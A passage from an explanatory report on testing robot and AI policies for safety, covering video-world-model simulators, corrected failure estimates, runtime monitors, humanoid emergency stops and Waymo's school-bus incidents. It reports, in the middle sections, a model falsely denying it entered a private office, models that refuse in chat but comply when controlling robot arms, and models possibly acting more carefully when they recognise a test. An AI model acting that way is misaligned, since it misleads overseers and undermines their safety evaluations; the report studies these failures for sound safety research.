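where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference that the simulator got backwards, then averages these over all the policies. Swapping two policies with real success rates of 60% and 62% therefore counts for little, while swapping one at 30% with one at 80% counts for a lot.

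The predicted success rates were too low, whereas the simulator in the invented example was too optimistic. Choromanski and colleagues link the error to the model's difficulty simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. These rates measure whether the robot finishes a task, so a simulator that underestimates them can still miss dangerous behaviour. A model that simulates contact badly could make a policy look clumsy with a snack bar and also fail to show its gripper pressing on someone's hand.

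The researchers also tested conditions that were not in the policies' training. An image editor made one of four changes to the overhead picture: a coloured cloth as the background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, such as a toy jeep or a blue teacup. A second version of Veo then generated the other three views. The team recreated the edited scenes with real objects and ran five versions of the policy in them.

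For the best of these policies, the video model correctly predicted that soft toys would matter least, the background more, and an unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and the MMRV was 0.06. The correct order is more persuasive than the correlation, which was calculated from only four kinds of change. The videos also showed why the policy failed with unfamiliar objects. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, an object from its training. Predictions of how the five policies would compare with one another were weakest for unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly and differed little.

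All these changes were made one at a time, so the results don't show how well the video model would predict the effect of several at once, such as an unfamiliar object on a cluttered table with a new background.

### Probing safety in generated video

The same system can extend predictive red teaming from single pictures to whole runs. It can simulate situations that would be dangerous to test with a real robot, such as a knife on the table or a person in the scene.

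Choromanski and colleagues looked for scenes in which the danger depends on how the robot moves. An instruction to pour bleach over an electronic device is dangerous however the robot moves, so a separate check on instructions can catch it. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro discard any scene that had no hazard, could be judged from the picture or the instruction alone, or had no ambiguity. The ambiguity could be in which bottle to pick up, where to put it, or how to hold it, or a person could be within reach of the arm.

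In one simulated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was near the block. The best-performing policy moved its gripper to the block and touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop while scissors were still lying on it, which could have broken the screen. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

That confirms that generated video can reveal real hazards before anyone gets hurt. It doesn't show how often those hazards occur, because the researchers deliberately searched for them. Rebuilding only the scenes that look dangerous in video also misses cases where the video looks harmless but the real robot hurts someone. To find those cases, developers would have to stage a random sample of the scenes that passed.

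Eight seconds is also too short to test a whole delivery. The warehouse robot covers 16 metres in that time, which is enough to test one encounter at a side passage.

### RoboWorld and longer videos

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) extended the runs to 30 seconds and replaced the human judges with a language model. They compared their results with RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on trials of robot arms in many real places. They ran the same eight policies in generated video, starting from the first images of those trials, and scored 4,186 rollouts.

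The average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.970, about what one swap between neighbouring policies would produce. The whole comparison took 100 processor-hours on high-end graphics processors. The match improved with more trials, which suggests that part of the success comes from covering many tasks and places.

Longer runs are difficult because a world model generates each picture from its earlier ones, so errors accumulate. A model trained only on real recordings never learns to handle its own mistakes. Training it on its own output keeps the pictures plausible but makes them follow the robot's commands less faithfully, because the recorded result of an action no longer matches the scene the model has generated. This error would be especially serious in a safety test, because a world model trained on robots that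 usually stop for people might show the warehouse robot stopping even though the policy had commanded it to drive on.

Jeon and colleagues used a compromise in which the model corrects its own output one small step at a time and sometimes goes back to the recording. On a small test set, they trained models on 15-frame clips and had them generate 30 frames. After frame 15, their method's error on a measure of visual difference was 0.077, compared with at least 0.106 for four other training methods.

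They also checked the larger model against 256 recorded runs that it had not seen. They gave it the first pictures and the recorded actions from each run, then compared 20 seconds of generated video with what had happened. Any developer who relies on a world model can do this, and should include recordings of collisions and near misses, because a model can reproduce smooth runs well and still be wrong about impacts.

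The scoring method also affects how well simulation predicts real performance. If an object vanishes from the video just as the robot is about to put it down, a judge that can only mark success or failure counts this as the policy's failure. RoboWorld's judge gives 0 to 5 points for progress and checks for video errors in the wrist camera view, where they are most obvious. With success-or-failure scoring, the correlation between the rankings fell from 0.970 to 0.922. Partial credit is less helpful for safety, because if the video breaks down just as the gripper reaches a person's hand, the points already earned don't show whether the robot would have stopped.

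Jeon and colleagues then edited the starting pictures to show eight extreme settings, including a mine tunnel, an operating room and the inside of a spacecraft. Across 746 starting pictures, the policies' scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the same RoboArena leaderboard as before, which is based on trials in ordinary places. Nobody ran the policies in a mine or a spacecraft. The policies kept roughly the same order when the scenery changed in the simulator, but this can't show that the predictions would hold in those settings, because a world model whose output didn't change with the scenery would also produce a high correlation.

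### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Developers don't need a calibrated simulator if they can measure its error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduced SureSim, a method that combines many simulated trials with a few real ones. For each real trial, developers also run the same policy in a simulated copy of the scene, with the same objects in the same places.

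Let $S$ be 1 if the robot fails in simulation and 0 if it doesn't, and let $R$ be the same for the real trial. With $N$ simulated scenes and $n$ further scenes run both ways, the corrected failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - S_i)$$

The first part is the simulator's answer, and the second is its average error. If the warehouse robot fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated scenes, and in 200 paired scenes it fails 2% of the time in simulation and 5% of the time in reality, the corrected rate is

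$$\hat p = 0.02 + (0.05 - 0.02) = 0.05$$

or 5%. The 200 real trials by themselves would have given 5% too, so in this case the simulator seems to have added nothing. Its contribution is to correct for an unlucky choice of scenes. If the robot had failed in 3% of the paired scenes in simulation, against 2% in the large set, the paired scenes would have been harder than usual, and the corrected rate would be 4%.

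The simulator can also narrow the range of uncertainty, but only if it fails in the same scenes as the real robot. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - S)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{N}$$

With 10,000 simulated scenes, the second term is tiny. The first term depends on how often the simulated and real results disagree in the same scene. In the example, the robot fails in 4 of the 200 paired scenes in simulation and in 10 of them in reality. The table uses a bell-curve approximation.

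| Simulated failures that also happen in reality | Approximate 95% range for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 out of 4 | 2.6% to 7.4% |
| 2 out of 4 | 1.9% to 8.1% |
| 0 out of 4 | 1.3% to 8.7% |
| Real trials only, no simulator | 2.0% to 8.0% |

If the simulator predicts every real failure, the 200 pairs are as informative as about 320 real trials. If it predicts half of them, using the simulator makes almost no difference. If it fails in the wrong scenes, the range is wider than it would be without the simulator. The simulator's overall failure rate is the same in all three cases. A high correlation across policies, like those in the Veo and RoboWorld studies, doesn't show which of these cases applies, because it compares averages rather than individual scenes.

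Badithela and colleagues use a stricter calculation that is valid for any number of trials, but it gives wider ranges. One reason is that a real result can only be 0 or 1, while the difference between two results can be −1, 0 or 1, so the calculation has to cover a wider spread. In tests with two kinds of robot policy, SureSim reduced the number of hardware trials needed for a given precision by 20% to 25%, which would cut 200 trials to between 150 and 160. The researchers also describe a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help. A more cautious version of SureSim also calculates a range from the real trials alone. This limits the loss of precision when the simulator is poor but makes the range slightly wider when the simulator is good.

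The guarantee requires random samples of real use, as it does in a test without a simulator. Both sets of scenes must be sampled this way, so developers can't pair only the scenes that are easy to set up.

Rare failures are still hard to measure this way. If the robot hits someone in one real run out of 10,000, there is a 98% chance that 200 paired trials will include no real collision. If the simulator also shows none in those scenes, the average error is zero and the corrected rate equals the simulator's rate, whether or not that rate is accurate. By the $3/n$ rule, the 200 pairs show only that collisions missed by the simulator probably happen in less than 1.5% of runs, and simulating another million scenes wouldn't lower that figure.

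Developers can get a much stronger result from the same number of trials by making a known hazard common in the test, as in importance sampling. If a dummy steps out in all 200 real trials and the robot stops every time, it probably hits people in less than 1.5% of such encounters. If these happen in one run out of 10,000, the hazard adds at most 1.5 collisions per million runs. This result covers only the encounter they staged.

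### From written answers to robot control

Developers can test general AI models with even fewer resources by describing a situation in words and asking the models what they would do. Safety tests for these models, including much of the ASIMOV benchmark, developed from this approach. Several studies from late 2026 compare such answers with what the same models do when controlling a robot.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well in written versions of the situations, but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

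The researchers' explanation is that the models often fail to understand their surroundings. A model given a written description can read that there is a toddler and that the object is a knife, but a model controlling a robot has to work out both from pictures while also planning its movements. Good values don't help if it hasn't recognised the knife. This explanation fits the office case less well, because confusion about the rooms could explain why the robot went in, but not why the model denied going in when it suspected that it had.

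Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures and ran the robots only in simulation, so 30% is not an estimate of how often household robots would hand knives to toddlers. The study does measure the difference between two tests of the same models, and that difference is large enough to show that a good written score can't replace a test with a robot body.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested models on five unsafe tasks, with names such as "burner", "toaster" and "pour", as written requests, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. The simulated and real robots used the same software interface, so a model's commands had the same form in both. The main finding was that models that refuse a request in chat don't reliably refuse it when they control the arms. The simulated tests had only five trials for each combination of model, task and type of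 control, so a model that refused all five could still comply up to 45% of the time.

*SayDo* (2026) tested six models on 11 simulated tasks with well-known hazards, such as mixing bleach with acid or a flame near fabric. In some runs, the operator insisted after the model objected. The study also used a language model to check whether the model controlling the robot had noticed the hazard and whether it seemed to realise that it was in a test. The second check matters for any simulated test of a general model because a language model, unlike a walking policy, may recognise that its surroundings are artificial. If it is more careful there, the test will overstate its safety. *SayDo* warns that a good score does not certify that a model is safe to use on robots.

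There is some direct evidence that a safety result for vision-language-action models can carry over from simulation to hardware. *HazardArena* (2026) compared training a model called π0 on safe tasks alone with training it on safe tasks plus examples of refusing dangerous tasks. The researchers then repeated the comparison on a real robot arm, with 100 trials for each instruction across five groups of tasks, which included handing things to a baby and mixing cleaning products.

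| Training | Safe tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Safe tasks and refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% |

The real-world results followed the same pattern as the simulated ones. A model that had learned only safe tasks used the same skills to carry out dangerous instructions, and refusal training almost stopped this without making the model worse at safe tasks. Refusal training made such a large difference that even a poorly calibrated simulator would probably have detected it. The 0.4% counts only completed tasks, 2 in 500 trials, so a trial in which the arm knocked over an open bottle of bleach before mixing it would have counted in the model's favour.

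## What catches the failures that testing missed, and how do they shape the next version?

The warehouse robot may pass every test its developers can think of and then meet a forklift with raised forks, which none of the tests included. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on whether something detects the problem in time and the robot has a safe way to respond. Afterwards, the developers have to work out what happened and make sure the next version can handle it.

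### Noticing trouble during a run

A monitor is a program that runs alongside the policy and calculates a score several times a second. A high score means the robot may be in unfamiliar conditions or about to fail.

The score can measure how far the network's internal numbers are from those for the training data. RoboART makes this comparison with edited pictures before a robot goes into use, and a monitor can make it with live pictures. The score can also measure how much the outputs of several networks differ, as SOOPER's penalty does, but Sinha and colleagues point out that running several copies of a large general model takes too much computing power.

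Another kind of monitor compares what should have happened with what did. If the warehouse robot brakes as hard as it can from 2 metres per second on a dry floor, it should slow to about 1 metre per second after 0.2 seconds. If it is still moving at 1.6, the floor is slippery. The robot may detect this too late to help with the current stop, but it can drive more slowly from then on.

A score for how unfamiliar conditions are is an imperfect measure of danger. A new poster on the wall could raise the score, while a person stepping out too close in an ordinary aisle might not. Sinha and colleagues describe newer monitors that try to judge danger directly, either by using a world model to predict what will go wrong or by having a language model check proposed actions.

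### Setting the alarm threshold

Developers also have to decide how high the score must be before the monitor raises an alarm. Conformal prediction is a way to choose this threshold that keeps false alarms under a set limit, whatever the distribution of the scores. Developers record $n$ successful runs that the policy didn't train on, note the highest score in each, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. For a false alarm limit of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

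$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a limit of 5%, $k$ is 100 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

This works because one more successful run under the same conditions would make 100 scores, and the new score is equally likely to be in any position from lowest to highest. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five, which has a 5% chance of happening. That 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the developers might have recorded. For any one set, the true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

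The calculation uses only successful runs, so it doesn't show how many failures the monitor will catch. Developers have to measure that separately, on failed runs. Here are invented results for 100,000 runs of the warehouse robot, in which one run in 1,000 is heading for a failure and the monitor catches 80% of those.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs heading for a failure | 80 | 20 |
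| 99,900 other runs | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only one alarm in 63 is real. At 50 deliveries an hour, each robot would raise a false alarm about every 24 minutes, and the staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The developers could lower the limit on the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, but they would need at least 999 successful runs to set the threshold, and the higher threshold would miss more failures.

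The 5% limit also holds only while new runs resemble the recorded ones. If the developers recorded their 99 runs in a dry summer, wet floors in winter could push the scores of many harmless runs over the threshold. Staff would notice these false alarms, but they wouldn't notice a new hazard that left the score low, as the forklift might if the monitor relied on the ankle-height laser scanner. Retraining the policy also changes the network's internal numbers, so a monitor that uses them needs a new threshold for each version.

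### What the robot should do next

An alarm is useful only if the robot can respond safely. It can slow down, stop, back away or ask a person for help. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots can overwhelm their human supervisors by asking too often. Waiting for an answer also takes time, so the warehouse robot should stop before it asks.

An emergency button can usually stop a robot arm fixed to the floor by cutting its power. But a humanoid needs power to balance, so cutting it makes the robot collapse, possibly onto someone. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes work with Siemens on how to stop a humanoid safely. Operators can first command it to stand still with its arms at its sides, then attach a harness and switch it off. But moving to that position can be dangerous if people are close by, the floor is slippery or the robot is holding something.

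The researchers ran simulations, concentrating on rare but critical states, to find out when the robot could stop safely. They used the results to build a monitor called PRISM, which warns an operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely. Siemens demonstrated PRISM on a commercial humanoid a little over 1.2 metres tall. For now a person has to respond to the warning, but the researchers hope robots will eventually use PRISM to avoid such situations themselves.

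Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid robot for warehouses and factories. In an earlier version, pressing the emergency button triggered a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over (heise online, *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*). Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, also responds to people without anyone pressing a button. The company's announcement, quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026), describes the robot as "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

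Kneeling is a sensible response, because a robot that is already low won't fall as far if it loses power or balance. The company's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. The video shows that Digit 5 can kneel, but only repeated trials could show how often it kneels in time, or what happens when it is carrying a heavy box.

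Agility Robotics has also proposed an international standard for robots that have to balance actively, which Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* calls "dynamically stable industrial mobile manipulators". Koetsier (October 2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reported that safety standards for humanoids working without fences were nowhere near ready, although several companies expected to have such robots in use within 18 months. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that adoption of key existing safety standards lagged behind the technology.

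### Learned or enforced safety?

Digit's emergency stop works regardless of what its policy has learned. Engineers disagree about how much of a robot's safety should come from separate mechanisms like this and how much from what the policy learns.

A mechanism separate from the policy can be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and retraining the policy doesn't change it. Digit's safety functions run on a dedicated industrial computer that meets "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this by testing would take about 3 million hours, or 342 years, without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of the parts and the circuit's ability to detect its own faults. No one can do that calculation for a large neural network. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving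 vehicle safety for about 30 years, gives another reason for a separate mechanism in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He predicts that systems learned from end to end will handle ordinary driving better but will be hard to correct in unusual cases.

The argument for learned safety is strongest for semantic hazards. A filter that keeps a robot half a metre from people won't stop it dropping a blanket over a space heater. Sinha and colleagues conclude that protecting a robot that can do almost anything may require an equally broad understanding of what is dangerous, which at present means another learned model. They also warn that separate modules can be unsafe together even when each works as intended, for example if one relies on information that another supplies too late or in a different form. A policy that relies entirely on its filter for safety may also never learn to act cautiously,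 as in the CBF-RL experiments.

Many developers combine a cautious policy with an enforced limit, because one can catch the other's mistakes. Suppose the warehouse robot's policy fails to brake for one person in 10,000, and a separate emergency brake fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the robot hits one person in 10 million. But if both rely on the same camera, and a dirty lens hides one person in 100,000 from both, the robot hits people about 100 times as often. An emergency brake with its own sensor therefore adds far more protection than one that shares the policy's camera. For collisions, the combination seems clearly better than either alone, but nobody has an equally simple backup for the case of the blanket and the heater.

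### From a school bus to a software fix

When a failure gets past all these protections, developers reconstruct the incident from the robot's logs, create variations of it, correct the system, check for regressions and release the new version in stages. Waymo's robotaxis are an unusually well-documented example because regulators have published much of the correspondence.

In the US, drivers near a school bus must stop when it flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign to let children on or off. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says there had probably been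 other such incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) illustrates what it takes to reconstruct an incident. For each one, the regulator asked for the exact software version, any exchange with a remote worker, and video from at least 30 seconds before the violation until 30 seconds after it. It also asked for the video to be synchronised with the car's speed, its planned paths and the paths it had predicted for others on the road.

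According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses, when a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the failure was a regression. The two modules were unsafe in combination.

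The fix gave staying still for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo could make this change directly because its system has separate parts for predicting and for choosing what to do, even if some of those parts are learned. A policy trained only by reinforcement learning has no such priority to edit, so its developers would have to retrain it and find out what else had changed.

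Either way, the developers should reconstruct the incident in a simulator and vary it. With four directions of approach, five patterns of flashing lights, five arrangements of other traffic and 10 moments for a child to step out, one incident becomes 1,000 scenes. These go into a permanent test set that every later version has to pass. Developers still need held-out scenes, because the permanent set shows only that old failures haven't come back. The permanent tests also have to run the whole system, because a test of Waymo's new prediction method alone might have shown only that it predicted better than the old one.

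### What a staged release can catch

In a staged release, a few vehicles get the new version first, and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong. Waymo's safety committee decided on 30 October to release the fix outside the normal schedule, and the company installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

Releasing software in stages catches common faults well but not rare ones. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the school bus fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. At 2 million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. The table shows how long it would take, on average, to see one citation at each stage of a release.

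| Share of the fleet with the new version | Miles per week | Average time to one citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 60 weeks |
| 10% | 200,000 | 6 weeks |
| 100% | 2 million | 4 days |

Not every violation leads to a citation, so a company watching its own logs would find the fault sooner than one relying on citations. Even so, a cautious release with two weeks at each of the first two stages would probably have missed the fault. Timing also matters, because a version tested in July will encounter very few school buses.

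### Violations after the fix

On 20 November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that the company's cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 times a week. Five of these violations happened after 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that software updates were in place (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). In one of the five, a student was still in the road. Some of these cars may not have had the fix yet, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November.

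That explanation can't account for later violations. Another violation happened on 1 December, the district told Reuters, whose report is reproduced by the AI Incident Database. That month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. Two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026 the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

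The fix didn't solve the problem, as there were five more violations between the letter and mid-January. Allowing for holidays, that period had about five weeks of school, so the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight. Even at the old rate, five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so it's unclear from these figures whether the fix reduced the rate.

One of the later violations had a cause that the fix didn't address. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car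 drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the car stopped as it should have, and the worker it asked for help then gave it the wrong answer. Asking for help can therefore introduce new failures, so tests need to include wrong answers as well as late ones. Waymo could make the car stay stopped whenever its sensors detect flashing red lights, whatever the worker replies, although it might then get stuck behind a bus with faulty lights.

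There may have been a third cause. Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation doesn't match the videos, because in many of them the car doesn't visibly slow down or stop. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that some cars didn't stop before reaching the bus. A car that never slows down may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, and new priorities wouldn't help with that.

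On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, called a recall query, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that it will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified came after the company finished installing the fix. This doesn't necessarily mean the rate was higher after the fix, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year had passed since.

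The number of incidents would help, but the regulator's filing marks it as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". If that is right, Austin had gone about 20 school weeks without a citation, when the old rate would have produced around 30. Unless Waymo's cars now meet far fewer buses there, this is strong evidence that something eventually worked. It is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because the incidents after the software fix could have happened before March or led to no citation.

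### What fleet records show and what they miss

Fleet records are the logs, complaints, citations and crash reports that build up while robots are in use. They can reveal hazards that nobody thought to test. In May 2026, for example, Waymo recalled software that could let its cars drive onto flooded roads, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Fleet records also show how often each situation occurs in real use, which developers need to know to set the weights in importance sampling. They cover distances that no test programme could match, as Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025.

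Those miles are weaker evidence about the current software than they seem. Koopman points out that most of them were driven on earlier versions, and the school bus fault appeared after the 100 million miles. A good overall record can also hide poor performance in one situation. In a statement Koopman quotes, Waymo responded to questions about the buses by saying that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show that the cars are safe around school buses. Koopman says a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation.

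The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused. If Waymo's figure is right, a complete stop during those hours could have led to more injuries elsewhere, because human drivers would have replaced some of Waymo's trips. But Koopman also suggested avoiding known bus stops at the scheduled times, which would have protected the children with far less disruption to the service. That seems the better option until a fix is proven.

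Fleet records also depend on someone noticing. Austin could count violations because all 519 of its buses have cameras. In a district without cameras, the same violation might be recorded only in Waymo's logs, where the company would have to look for it. A near miss may leave no record if the car's sensors never detected the child.

Even a complete count of violations must be converted to a rate before robotaxis can be compared with human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes the November fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman disputes this with a rough comparison of 12 violations per 100 Waymo cars in Austin (24 violations for about 200 cars) against about 1 per 100 for human drivers. But a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day, and if it meets 12 times as many stopped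 buses as a private car, the two rates per encounter are the same. Both sides need to know how many times each vehicle encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA asked for in its request to Waymo.

Makers of humanoid robots have much less information about failures in use. Koetsier quotes an estimate by Erikk Cass, of the data company iMerit, that they are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems needed to learn from those failures. iMerit has an interest in that conclusion, but the difference is real. Other people's cameras can record a robotaxi breaking traffic laws, whereas the person hurt by a robot in a private home may be the only witness.
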